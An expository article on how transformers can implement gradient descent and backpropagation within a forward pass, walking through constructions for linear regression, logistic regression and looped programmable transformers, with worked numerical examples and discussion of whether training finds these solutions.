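# Backpropagation inside a transformer's forward pass: the constructions and what they prove

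## Backpropagation, attention and the question

A transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models, processes a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces, by alternately passing information between positions and transforming each position on its own. Training sets the network's weights, which then stay fixed while the model answers prompts. A trained model can still learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Since the weights don't change, this learning has to happen in the activations, the temporary numbers the network computes between input and output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the weights as storing a general procedure acquired in training and the activations as storing whatever the model has extracted from the prompt.

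Several groups of theorists have proved that this general procedure could be the one engineers use to train neural networks, gradient descent with gradients computed by backpropagation. With suitable weights, a transformer's layers can train a second neural network on the examples in the prompt, including the backward pass, within one forward pass (a single run from input to output). From here on, "outer transformer" means the model with the fixed weights, and "inner network" means the network it trains, which exists only as numbers in the outer transformer's activations.

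### The inner network and its gradients

A feed-forward network sends a vector through N layers in turn. Layer j multiplies its input by a weight matrix V(j) and applies a fixed function r to every entry of the result:

z(j) = V(j) p(j−1),  p(j) = r(z(j)),  for j = 1, …, N

Here p(0) is the input x, the vector z(j) holds layer j's pre-activations, p(j) holds its activations, and p(N) is the prediction. Layers 1 to N−1 are the hidden layers. A common choice of r is the ReLU, r(t) = max(0, t), whose slope r′ is 1 for positive t and 0 for negative t.

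A loss ℓ measures how far the prediction lies from the correct answer y, for instance ½‖p(N) − y‖². Over n examples the loss is the average L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(pᵢ(N), yᵢ), where w lists all the entries of V(1), …, V(N). One step of gradient descent moves the weights a little way in the direction that lowers L fastest, with a learning rate η that fixes the size of the step:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

Linear regression does not need such steps, because a formula gives the best weights directly. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (Alasmary, 2026) explains that deeper networks have no such formula because their weights sit inside nested nonlinear functions, so setting the gradient to zero gives equations that cannot be solved by inverting a matrix. The solution would also not be unique, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged. Gradient descent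 does not require solving these equations, because it uses only the value of the gradient at the current weights.

Backpropagation computes that gradient for all the weights in one sweep from the last layer to the first. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set it apart from earlier methods, such as the perceptron procedure, by its ability to create useful new features. Its central quantity is the error signal s(j), the derivative of the loss with respect to z(j). In the last layer the chain rule gives it directly:

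s(N) = r′(z(N)) ⊙ ∂ℓ/∂p(N)

The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and for the squared loss the second factor is simply p(N) − y. For a hidden layer, take neuron k in layer j and raise its pre-activation by a tiny amount δ. Its output changes by r′(z(j)ₖ) δ. Every neuron m in layer j+1 receives that change multiplied by the connecting weight V(j+1)ₘₖ, and the loss responds to each such change at the rate s(j+1)ₘ. Adding up over m gives the recursion:

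s(j) = r′(z(j)) ⊙ (V(j+1)ᵀ s(j+1)),  for j = N−1, …, 1

The transpose appears because the forward pass sums over the weights that enter a neuron, and the backward pass over the weights that leave it. What remains is the gradient for the weights themselves. A single weight V(j)ₖₗ affects only z(j)ₖ, where it multiplies p(j−1)ₗ, so the gradient for the whole matrix is the table of all products between an error signal and an input:

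∂ℓ/∂V(j) = s(j) p(j−1)ᵀ

The lecture notes *A Tutorial on Regression Analysis* (2025) condense the pattern to "gradient = error × input".

A network with one neuron per layer shows the whole cycle. Let N = 2, V(1) = 2 and V(2) = 3, with ReLU throughout, and let the only example be x = 1, y = 5. The forward pass gives p(1) = 2 and p(2) = 6, which is 1 too high. The error signals are s(2) = 1 and s(1) = 3 × 1 = 3, so the gradients are 1 × 2 = 2 for V(2) and 3 × 1 = 3 for V(1). With η = 0.01, V(2) becomes 2.98 and V(1) becomes 1.97, and the prediction falls to about 5.87.

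Imitating this computation requires two things that are not trivial for a transformer. The transformer must store activations and slopes from the forward pass, because the backward pass uses them, and it must multiply quantities that it has computed itself, such as V(j+1) and s(j+1).

### The transformer layer and its notebook

At each position i the outer transformer holds a column of D numbers, the token vector hᵢ, and updates it layer by layer. A layer has two parts. The first, attention, is the only place where information moves between positions:

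hᵢ ← hᵢ + Σₖ a(i,k) U hₖ,  where a(i,k) depends on the score ⟨Q hᵢ, K hₖ⟩

Q, K and U are the outer transformer's fixed query, key and value matrices. The value matrix is usually called V, but here V belongs to the inner network. Zhao likens attention to a memory with addresses, in which Q hᵢ is a request, each K hₖ is an address, and each U hₖ is the content stored there. A layer usually has several attention heads in parallel and adds up their outputs.

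Standard language models turn the scores into weights a(i,k) with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to 1. Many proofs replace softmax with something simpler. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) passes them through a ReLU and divides by the number of tokens, for technical convenience. Whether a result also holds with softmax depends on the construction.

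The second part of the layer is a small two-layer network, the MLP, which acts on each token vector alone:

hᵢ ← hᵢ + W₂ r(W₁ hᵢ)

Both updates begin with hᵢ because of the residual connection, which makes a layer add something to the token vector instead of replacing it. The constructions rely on this heavily, because it lets a token vector store several values that layers can update separately. Each construction divides the D coordinates into slots, say one for the input, one for the label and one for the inner weights. If the rows of U or W₂ are zero outside one slot, the layer changes only that slot. Zeros in the columns of Q, K, U or W₁ make the layer ignore the corresponding slots. An MLP can also erase a slot by adding the negative of its content, since r(−a) − r(a) = −a. The residual connection also suits gradient descent, because a gradient step adds −η∇L(w) to w.

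*In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2025) fills the slots in the order below. The right-hand column gives the numbers for the one-neuron-per-layer network above.

| Content of the slots | Symbols | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Example and current inner weights | x, y, V(1), V(2) | 1, 5, 2, 3 |
| Inner activations | p(1), p(2) | 2, 6 |
| Slopes of the activation function | r′(z(1)), r′(z(2)) | 1, 1 |
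| Derivative of the loss | p(2) − y | 1 |
| Error signals, last layer first | s(2), s(1) | 1, 3 |
| New inner weights | V(1), V(2) | 1.97, 2.98 |

With more than one example, each gets its own token vector and its own error signals, but the gradient step needs the average over all of them. Attention can compute this average because it sums over positions. Products are harder to compute. An MLP with ReLUs adds and truncates, so it can only approximate the product of two varying numbers. Attention does multiply, but it also mixes in the contents of other tokens. The constructions differ largely in how they compute these products and in what extra heads, layers or non-standard parts they need to do so.

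### The prompt

The proofs replace text with a cleaner input. In the format that Bai and colleagues use, each of the n examples occupies one token vector:

hᵢ = [xᵢ; yᵢ; 0, …, 0; 1; tᵢ]

The zeros are the spare slots, and the constant 1 lets a layer add fixed offsets. The query, xₙ₊₁, comes last, with a 0 in its label slot. The flag tᵢ is 1 for an example and 0 for the query. Without it, a layer that sums over positions would count the query as another training example with label 0. After the last layer, the query's label slot holds the model's prediction.

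Ordinary prompts look different in several ways. Their tokens are pieces of words rather than vectors of real numbers, and an input and its label do not arrive already joined in a single token. Language models also use a causal mask, which stops each position from attending to later ones, while the basic version in Bai and colleagues lets every token attend to every other. (They give a variant for the masked case.)

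Each token vector also has to be large enough to hold its own copy of w, the inner network's weights. In the setting of Wu and colleagues, the inner network has inputs and outputs of dimension d and hidden layers of K neurons, so w contains 2dK + (N−2)K² numbers. For d = 20, K = 50 and N = 4, that is 7,000 numbers.

### What counts as backpropagation inside a forward pass

Claims that a transformer "does gradient descent" vary a good deal in strength. For the claim to be about backpropagation, four things should hold:

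1. The inner network's weights sit in the outer transformer's activations.
2. Error signals cross at least one hidden layer of the inner network.
3. The outer transformer applies the updated inner weights to the query.
4. The outer transformer's own weights never change.

The second condition excludes linear regression. A linear model has no hidden layer, so its gradient is the prediction error times the input and there is nothing to propagate. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), which did much to start this line of work, does not meet the condition. It matches K layers to K gradient steps on linear models, and leaves gradients for weights deep inside a network as a possibility for other architectures.

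A correct final answer is not sufficient either. One could estimate the same gradient without error signals by nudging each inner weight in turn and recording the change in the loss. Zhao also describes universality theorems showing that a transformer can approximate any continuous rule that maps a prompt's examples and query to a prediction. Training a network for a few steps and then applying it to the query is such a rule, if the inner network and its loss are smooth enough. But the theorems do not require the transformer to hold a recognisable w anywhere. The conditions above concern the intermediate quantities, so a test of a trained model has to examine those as well as the outputs.

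The inner backward pass goes from the inner network's last layer to its first, but the outer transformer computes it going up through its own layers. The transformer's lower layers compute p(1), p(2) and so on up to p(N), and the layers above them compute s(N), then s(N−1), and so on until the gradient is complete. Each further gradient step needs more layers on top, so a transformer of a given depth can perform only a limited number of steps. Chen, Ganti and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, avoid this limit by having a single-layer transformer write out intermediate tokens and run again after each one. This also trains an N-layer network on examples in the prompt, but over many forward passes.

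A separate backpropagation trained the outer transformer. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, works through it by hand for a small GPT-like model. The loss compares the model's predicted next tokens with the actual ones, the error signals pass back through the attention layers and MLPs to the token embeddings, and the gradients update the outer weights. This training ends before a user types a prompt. The inner backpropagation has its own loss, over the n examples in the prompt, and changes only w. When someone trains a transformer from scratch on prompts full of examples, the outer backpropagation adjusts the weights that determine how the transformer learns from a prompt, which is why Bai and colleagues class such training as a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn.

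### Three questions

A construction proves that weights exist with which a transformer runs backpropagation in its forward pass, either by writing them down or by bounding their size. It doesn't show that training finds such weights or that a particular model has them, though much of the theory of transformers makes it easy to assume so. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, observe that a large body of work uses handcrafted weights or complexity arguments to establish what transformers can do, but that little of it examines whether such solutions are learnable.

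Some tasks that transformers can express are hard for them to learn. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives the example of regular languages, the patterns that a machine with finitely many states can check. Transformers of suitable form can recognise these languages but are hard to train on tasks of that kind. In other cases training does find the construction. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) first proves that a one-layer transformer can predict from the K examples nearest to the query, and then, in a separate theorem, that gradient descent recovers the constructed weights. The second theorem also requires that the value matrix stay frozen and that the training signal include the correct intermediate state after the first step. Rizvi-Martel and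 colleagues bound how many samples suffice to learn a class of handcrafted programs, but their learner draws weights at random until some set fits the data, which is not how language models are trained.

The answers to the three questions constrain one another. If a model runs backpropagation internally, then weights for it exist at that model's size. If no transformer of a certain depth and width can run it, training cannot produce one that does, so the layer counts and widths in the constructions matter even to someone who cares only about real models. However, a yes to the first question leaves the other two open, and a yes to the second in a small synthetic setting does not carry over to a model trained on text. Answering the third requires looking inside the model, and Zhao still lists among the open problems whether interpretability methods can certify an in-context algorithm there.

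## One gradient step per attention layer for linear regression

In linear regression, the gradient sums error times input over the examples, and attention computes sums of the same form. Von Oswald and colleagues use this in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* to implement a full gradient step in one linear-attention layer with a single head.

### The construction

The inner model predicts wᵀx, where w holds one weight for each of the d coordinates of x. The loss and the gradient step are:

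L(w) = (1/2n) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ)²,  Δw = −(η/n) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

To answer the query, the transformer does not need Δw itself, only the change that Δw makes to a prediction. For any input x that change is:

Δwᵀx = −(η/n) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) ⟨xᵢ, x⟩

Each term is an error that belongs to example i, multiplied by an inner product between xᵢ and x. In linear attention the error can be the value and the inner product can be the score. Let the token vectors be hᵢ = [xᵢ; yᵢ] and let w₀ be the starting weights. With semicolons separating rows of blocks, the matrices are:

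Q = K = [I, 0; 0, 0],  U = (η/n) [0, 0; w₀ᵀ, −1]

Q and K keep the input and discard the label, so the score between tokens j and i is ⟨xⱼ, xᵢ⟩. U turns example i into (η/n)(w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ), placed in the label slot. The layer therefore changes each label as follows:

yⱼ ← yⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ (w₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = yⱼ − Δwᵀxⱼ

The layer subtracts Δwᵀxᵢ from each label yᵢ. This gives the same errors as adding Δw to the weights, because (w₀ + Δw)ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ equals w₀ᵀxᵢ − (yᵢ − Δwᵀxᵢ). A second layer with the same matrices therefore computes the gradient at the updated weights, and k layers perform k steps. The query's label slot starts at −w₀ᵀxₙ₊₁, and each layer subtracts its own Δwᵀxₙ₊₁ from it, so multiplying the final value by −1 gives the prediction.

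Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query x = 3, w₀ = 0 and η = 0.2, so that η/n = 0.1. On paper, the gradient at w = 0 is ½(−2 × 1 − 4 × 2) = −5, which moves w to 1. The next gradient is −2.5, which moves w to 1.5. In the first attention layer, the query has scores 3 and 6 with the two examples, whose values are −0.2 and −0.4. Its slot changes by 3 × (−0.2) + 6 × (−0.4) = −3. The label slots develop like this:

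| | Example x = 1 | Example x = 2 | Query x = 3 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 2 | −3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −4.5 | 4.5 |

The correct answer is 6, and each layer halves the remaining error. The construction leaves the query out of the keys and values. Including it would make no difference in layer 1, where its slot holds 0, but in layer 2 it would add 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 to its own slot.

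The inner weights 1 and 1.5 never appear in any token vector. The transformer stores only the residuals, which are the labels minus the predictions from those weights, so this construction also fails the condition that the inner weights be stored in the activations.

U contains the starting weights w₀ and is the same for every prompt. If the prompt has a 0 in the query's label slot, the arithmetic works only for w₀ = 0. This is a handicap when the tasks' weights have a nonzero average, because a good learner would start from that average. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) proves that, for such tasks, linear attention alone has an error that no choice of its weights can remove, and that adding a linear MLP reduces this error.

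The token format is less of an obstacle, because if inputs and labels arrive as separate tokens, one additional attention layer can use position information to copy each label next to its input. When von Oswald and colleagues trained two attention layers on such prompts, the model matched one gradient step rather than two. Its first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring token early in training, as copying would require. They got this result only with softmax in the first layer.

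### Building the step from general operations

In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) build their construction from a small set of operations. They use a standard transformer with softmax attention, a causal mask, layer normalisation and an MLP with GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. A single transformer layer can perform any one of the four operations they define on slots: "mov" copies a slot from an earlier position, "mul" multiplies two slots as matrices, "div" divides by a stored number, and "aff" adds fixed linear combinations of slots.

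A gradient step on one example then takes nine operations. The transformer:

1. copies x₁ to the position of its label y₁;
2. computes wᵀx₁;
3. subtracts y₁;
4. multiplies the error by x₁;
5. writes the starting weights w into a slot;
6. adds a term that keeps the weights small;
7. takes the step, which gives w′;
8. copies w′ to the query's position;
9. multiplies w′ by the query.

The multiplications rely on the curve of GeLU near zero, where it behaves like t/2 plus a multiple of t². In the combination below the linear parts and the separate squares cancel, and the cross term remains:

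ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b))

The formula is accurate only for small inputs. For a = 1 and b = 2, it gives about 0.25 instead of 2. Dividing both inputs by 10 first and multiplying the result by 100 gives 1.95. A larger divisor gets closer to 2 but requires more numerical precision from the network.

This construction needs more layers than the linear-attention one, which handles all examples at once. One step on one example takes a constant number of layers and a width proportional to d, so a pass through n examples takes a number of layers proportional to n. However, the construction stores w′ in a slot where later layers can use it, and its four operations aren't specific to gradient descent or to linear models. Akyürek and colleagues use the same operations to update the exact solution of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) one example at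 a time, which requires width proportional to d².

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear-attention layer on a stream of new regression tasks, mostly with ten input dimensions and ten examples each. They then compared it with their construction, after tuning the construction's one free parameter, η. On 10,000 new tasks, the two made nearly the same predictions, and the linear models implied by those predictions were also nearly the same.

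Different algorithms can produce similar outputs, so they also compared the weights. Multiplying U by a constant and dividing the scores by it leaves the layer's output unchanged, and once they had corrected for this freedom, the trained matrices matched the constructed ones. A layer with the average of both sets of weights had the same loss as either. This is very direct evidence that training found this construction, at least for one layer and this task. They call such models mesa-optimizers, meaning trained networks that themselves run an optimizer.

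When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the loss rose steeply for both the trained layer and gradient descent with a fixed step size. In the example above, if the inputs double to 2 and 4 and the labels to 4 and 8, the step size of 0.2 becomes too large, and w alternates between 0 and 4 instead of settling at 2.

With more layers, the trained models did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. Von Oswald and colleagues could explain most of the difference by a variant that they call GD++. Here the layer also changes the inputs:

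xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

The same attention head can do this if the upper left block of U is −γI instead of 0. This helps because a loss usually curves more steeply in some directions than in others. The step size has to be small enough for the steepest direction, which makes progress slow along the shallow ones. The transformation turns a curvature λ into λ(1 − γλ)², which flattens steep directions more than shallow ones. For tasks with 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from 0.097 to 7.712, and the trained two-layer model had γ = 0.099. By the formula, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature falls from about 80 to about 16.

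GD++ matched a model that applied one trained layer twice, and the trained weights again agreed with the constructed ones. To match five layers with separate weights, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer, ten fitted numbers in all, and this time averaging the trained and constructed weights raised the loss. For deeper models, the evidence therefore comes more from behaviour than from the weights.

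Standard components weaken the match further. A single softmax head could not reproduce one gradient step. Two heads came closer, because the second head can subtract the unwanted constant in softmax scores (roughly, eᵗ ≈ 1 + t). The trained weights showed this cancellation, although the loss stayed somewhat above that of gradient descent. Layer normalisation also worsened both the loss and the agreement with gradient descent.

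### Theorems about training

Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best possible linear-attention layer for such regression tasks performs one gradient step, which supports the single-layer experiments. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (Huang, Wang and Lee, 2025) extends this result to a model that must output the weight vector itself, where the best step size is n/(n + d + 1) for n examples in d dimensions. By the paper's formulas, this single step leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the initial squared error in the weights. With 10 dimensions and 20 examples, that is 35%, even though 20 noiseless examples determine the weights exactly.

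Ahn and colleagues (2023) study inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. The best layer for such inputs performs preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix A before taking the step. If A were the inverse of the covariance matrix of the prompt's inputs, one step would solve the regression exactly. But A is part of the outer transformer's weights and cannot change with the prompt, so the best choice is close to the inverse covariance of the population of inputs. Ahn and colleagues also prove that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the one-layer solution, as do Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*.

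Models with several layers are much harder to analyse. Ahn and colleagues could show only that some of the points where the training loss has zero gradient correspond to gradient descent. In *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) loop one linear-attention layer, so that all steps share the same weights. They prove that the best such model performs one preconditioned step per loop, and that gradient flow gets close to that model when the inputs have equal variance in all directions.

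Two features limit how far this result applies to ordinary training. Most entries of the matrices are fixed at the values the construction needs, and training adjusts only A and one other vector, which the convergence proof also sets to zero. The theorem on the best model also requires very long prompts, about 41 million examples for five dimensions and two loops. In the experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, however, A came close to the predicted matrix even with fewer examples than dimensions, and models trained with two or five loops kept improving when they ran for more loops at test time. Huang and colleagues point out that the loss the theorem guarantees is no better than that of a single gradient step. They reduce the required number of examples to roughly d, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that looping then helps.

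Huang and colleagues also let their one-layer model use a chain of thought, writing out the new weight vector after each gradient step. About log d steps then recover the true weights almost exactly, and the model learns to do this when trained by gradient flow. The training data contain the correct weight vector after every step, so the theorem shows that a layer can learn gradient descent from worked solutions. Showing that it can learn this from questions and answers alone would be a stronger result.

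### Rival explanations

All this evidence comes from linear attention or close relatives of it. The starting observation for standard transformers was more general. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) reported that transformers trained on 20-dimensional linear regression perform about as well as least squares, which gives the weights with the smallest squared error. The transformer's normalised error was 0.02 with 20 examples, enough for least squares to be exact, and 0.0006 with 40.

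Agreement with least squares does not identify the algorithm, since gradient descent also converges to least squares if run for long enough. Akyürek and colleagues found that the algorithm that best describes a model depends on the model's depth. One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, though still not close to it. Models with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When the labels contained noise, large models behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty for that amount of noise.

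They also trained small networks to read intermediate results from the activations of a 16-layer model. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ became readable around layer 7 and the least-squares weights around layer 12. That order is consistent with both gradient descent and the exact solution, so the results suggest that the model computes something like these weights but don't show how.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, compared the speed of improvement from layer to layer. They used a GPT-2 model with softmax attention and trained a separate output layer for each depth. Their preferred candidate is Iterative Newton, a method that improves an estimate M of the inverse of S = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ:

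M ← 2M − MSM,  w = M Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

In the worked example S is 5 and Σ yᵢxᵢ is 10. Starting from M = 0.1, Newton's method predicts 3, 4.5, 5.63 and 5.98 for x = 3, while gradient descent predicts 3, 4.5, 5.25 and 5.63. Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step, whereas Newton's method squares the fraction that remains, so its error soon becomes far smaller. Fu and colleagues found that each middle layer made about as much progress as three Newton iterations, and that some single layers made as much as hundreds of gradient steps. Like Newton's method and unlike plain gradient descent, the transformers also handled data whose curvature differs greatly between directions.

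This is strong evidence against one plain gradient step per layer in standard transformers, but weaker evidence against gradient-based methods in general. GD++ already corrects for curvature, and its input transformation resembles the beginning of a series for the inverse of S. Fu and colleagues also mention later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Iterative Newton. Whether the learned method is improved gradient descent or approximate Newton is therefore partly a matter of naming.

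A transformer might also solve linear regression with a closed formula. With one input variable, the least-squares weight is a ratio of two sums, and the division is the hard part for linear attention. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a linear-attention transformer that computes this solution approximately. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) does so with a causal mask and gives a numerical example in which a trained transformer uses the construction. That model was trained to output the least-squares estimate, with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, so the example shows that training can find this algorithm too, under conditions that favour it.

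None of these algorithms fits trained transformers perfectly. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that the squared error of trained transformers stops falling at about 10⁻⁵, nine orders of magnitude above that of gradient descent. The models also had trouble learning precise element-wise multiplication, which every construction here needs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes two possible causes: the architecture may be unable to express the algorithm precisely, or training may fail to find it. According to the paper, it is unclear whether results for simplified models carry over to standard ones.

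Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) argue in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* that transformers do not implement a general least-squares procedure, because their success depends on prompts resembling the training data. This dependence is stronger evidence against transformers using the exact formula, which works for any inputs, than against their using gradient descent with a step size fixed in training, which also fails on unfamiliar inputs. For instance, Gatmiry and colleagues' guarantee for new data requires the variance of the inputs to stay below twice its training value in every direction.

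### Softmax attention and logistic regression

For classification, softmax turns out to be an advantage. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, consider labels of +1 and −1, write zᵢ = yᵢxᵢ and use the exponential loss L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−wᵀzᵢ). Dividing its negative gradient by the loss gives:

−∇L(w)/L(w) = Σᵢ [exp(−wᵀzᵢ) / Σₖ exp(−wᵀzₖ)] zᵢ

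The fraction in brackets is a softmax over the scores −wᵀzᵢ. If one token holds w and attends to tokens that hold the zᵢ, a single softmax head computes this sum and the residual connection adds it to w, so each layer performs one exact step of normalised gradient descent. With more layers, the direction of w approaches the one that defines the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. Bai and colleagues instead use many ReLU heads to approximate ordinary gradient steps for logistic regression, and the number of heads grows roughly as 1/ε² for an error of ε.

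Zhang and Cao also prove that training leads to such a layer. They train it to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, but it learns the normalised version. Starting from zero, training can change only two numbers in this layer, and any positive values of the two give normalised gradient descent on rescaled data. The normalisation comes from softmax, and training determines the step size and the scale. Zhang and Cao read the result as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms other than those they are taught, but this simpler explanation seems better.

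### MLPs and fixed features

Linear regression is a narrow task, and von Oswald and colleagues widen it by placing an MLP before the attention layer. The MLP replaces each input x with a list of features m(x), and the attention layer then takes a gradient step on:

(1/2n) Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The experiment used sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. The trained transformer closely matched a control in which the attention weights came from the construction and only the MLP was trained.

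The prediction is now a nonlinear function of x. The forward pass still trains only W, the linear readout, even though the MLP and W together look like a two-layer network. The MLP's weights belong to the outer transformer, so they are the same for every prompt, and the forward pass computes no gradient for them. In the notation of the previous section, the model computes s(2) and the gradient s(2)p(1)ᵀ for V(2), but it does not run the recursion for s(1), and V(1) stays fixed.

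In that section's example, with V(1) = 2 and V(2) = 3, a readout step lowers the prediction from 6 to 5.96, whereas a full step of backpropagation lowers it to 5.87. More readout steps would close that gap, but they can't fix some errors. If the MLP gives two inputs the same features, every choice of W gives them the same prediction, however many examples in the prompt show that their labels differ. Correcting this requires changing V(1). To do that, the transformer has to multiply s(2) by the current V(2), which also changes as the inner network learns.

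## A looped transformer that runs backpropagation as a program

One way to multiply s(2) by the current V(2) is to store both in memory and have the transformer fetch and multiply them when instructed. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) build such a transformer in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. Its prompt contains the examples and a program for training the inner network. The transformer's fixed weights only execute the program's instructions, one per run through the layers. The output of each run becomes the input of the next. Giannou and colleagues describe their work as the first to show that a transformer can run stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each example, on models beyond linear regression.

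### Memory, addresses and copying

The input is a sequence of token vectors divided into three parts: commands, memory and a small scratchpad. Each token vector in the commands contains one instruction. The memory contains the examples, the inner weights and everything the program computes from them. The transformer copies the current instruction and its data into the scratchpad.

A matrix with d columns occupies d consecutive token vectors in memory, one per column. The memory therefore needs only one copy of the inner weights, whereas in the format described earlier every token vector carries its own copy. For the 7,000-weight inner network from that discussion, each token vector in memory needs to hold at most one matrix column of 50 numbers.

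Each position's address is its index in binary, with −1 in place of 0. With eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, position 5 has the address (1, −1, 1). The inner product of two addresses is the number of matching bits minus the number of differing bits, so with three bits it is 3 for an address with itself and at most 1 for two different addresses. A pointer is a copy of an address, stored in another token vector. If the pointer is the query and the addresses are the keys, the position with the matching address gets the highest score. Multiplying the scores by a large factor λ makes softmax put nearly all its weight there. With eight positions and λ = 10, every wrong position gets at most e⁻²⁰ times the weight of the right one, or about two billionths.

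In the basic version, reading and writing use the same attention pattern. The scratchpad token and the memory token it points to each attend equally to themselves and to each other, so both receive the average of their contents. An MLP then doubles the average and subtracts the token's own content, which leaves the content of the other token. If the scratchpad token holds 2 and the memory token holds 10, the average is 6. To read, the MLP puts 2 × 6 − 2 = 10 in the scratchpad token, and to write, it puts 2 × 6 − 10 = 2 in the memory token. The MLP uses a bit that marks scratchpad tokens to select which of the two changes. It adds a large negative number to the ReLU inputs of the tokens that should stay the same, which sets their update to zero. Either operation takes one layer with one head.

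### From subtraction to a choice of functions

Giannou and colleagues start with a computer that has only one instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). The instruction subtracts the number in cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or negative, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise, it continues with the next instruction. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any program.

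Giannou and colleagues' transformer for SUBLEQ has two heads and nine layers (they count ten in the conference version of the paper). It reads the instruction, reads both numbers, subtracts them bit by bit, writes the result back and updates the program counter, which points to the next instruction. A final MLP rounds every stored bit so that the small errors from softmax copying cannot build up.

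Training a neural network by subtraction alone would take an extremely long program. FLEQ, the more flexible instruction, therefore replaces subtraction with a choice of functions:

mem[c] ← f_m(mem[a], mem[b]);  if mem[flag] ≤ 0, go to instruction p

Here mem[a] is the number, vector or matrix stored at address a, and m selects one of the functions built into the outer transformer. An instruction's token vector contains the codes for a, b, c, m, flag and p, along with the dimensions of the data. To use only the function, a programmer can set the flag cell to 1 so that the jump never happens. To use only the jump, the programmer can point a, b and c to unused cells so that the function has no effect on the program.

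Each function is itself a small transformer. To multiply two numbers, attention computes their product z as a score and scales it down by a small factor c. Large constant scores dominate the softmax denominator, so after rescaling the output is about e^(cz) ≈ 1 + cz. An MLP can then recover z. Computing 2 × 3 this way gives 8.22 with c = 0.1 and 6.018 with c = 0.001. A smaller c is more accurate but requires more numerical precision, as with the GeLU formula of Akyürek and colleagues. The sigmoid function, σ(t) = eᵗ/(eᵗ + 1), is easier to compute because it is the softmax weight of a score t next to a score of 0.

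One run through the layers executes one instruction:

1. Attention copies the instruction at the program counter's address to the scratchpad.
2. Attention copies the data from addresses a and b.
3. An MLP moves the data to the scratchpad rows reserved for function m.
4. The function's own layers compute the result. All functions run in parallel, but only the selected one has received the data.
5. An MLP moves the result back to the common rows of the scratchpad.
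6. Attention and an MLP write the result to address c.
7. MLPs check the flag and set the program counter to p or to the next instruction.

The fourth step takes as many layers as the deepest function has, and the others take nine layers together.

### The backpropagation program

The inner network has one hidden layer of K sigmoid neurons, biases b(1) and b(2), and a single output o with no activation function. The loss is ½(o − y)², so the error signal at the output is s(2) = o − y. The program for one training step has 35 instructions. The table traces the program for a network with K = 1, V(1) = 2, V(2) = 3, and both biases 0, using the example x = 1, y = 5 and η = 0.1.

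| Instructions | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | z(1) = V(1)x + b(1) | 2 |
| 4 | p(1) = σ(z(1)) | 0.881 |
| 5–7 | o = V(2)p(1) + b(2) | 2.642 |
| 8 | s(2) = o − y | −2.358 |
| 9 | V(2)ᵀs(2) | −7.073 |
| 10–23 | s(1) = σ′(z(1)) ⊙ V(2)ᵀs(2) | −0.743 |
| 24–27 | Gradients for V(2), b(2), V(1), b(1) | −2.077, −2.358, −0.743, −0.743 |
| 28–35 | New V(2), V(1), b(2), b(1) | 3.208, 2.074, 0.236, 0.074 |

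After this step the prediction is 3.11, closer to the correct answer of 5. Weights, activations, error signals and gradients have their own addresses in memory, and the scratchpad holds them only while an instruction uses them. The hidden activation p(1), for example, stays in memory from instruction 4 until instruction 24 reads it again to compute the gradient for V(2).

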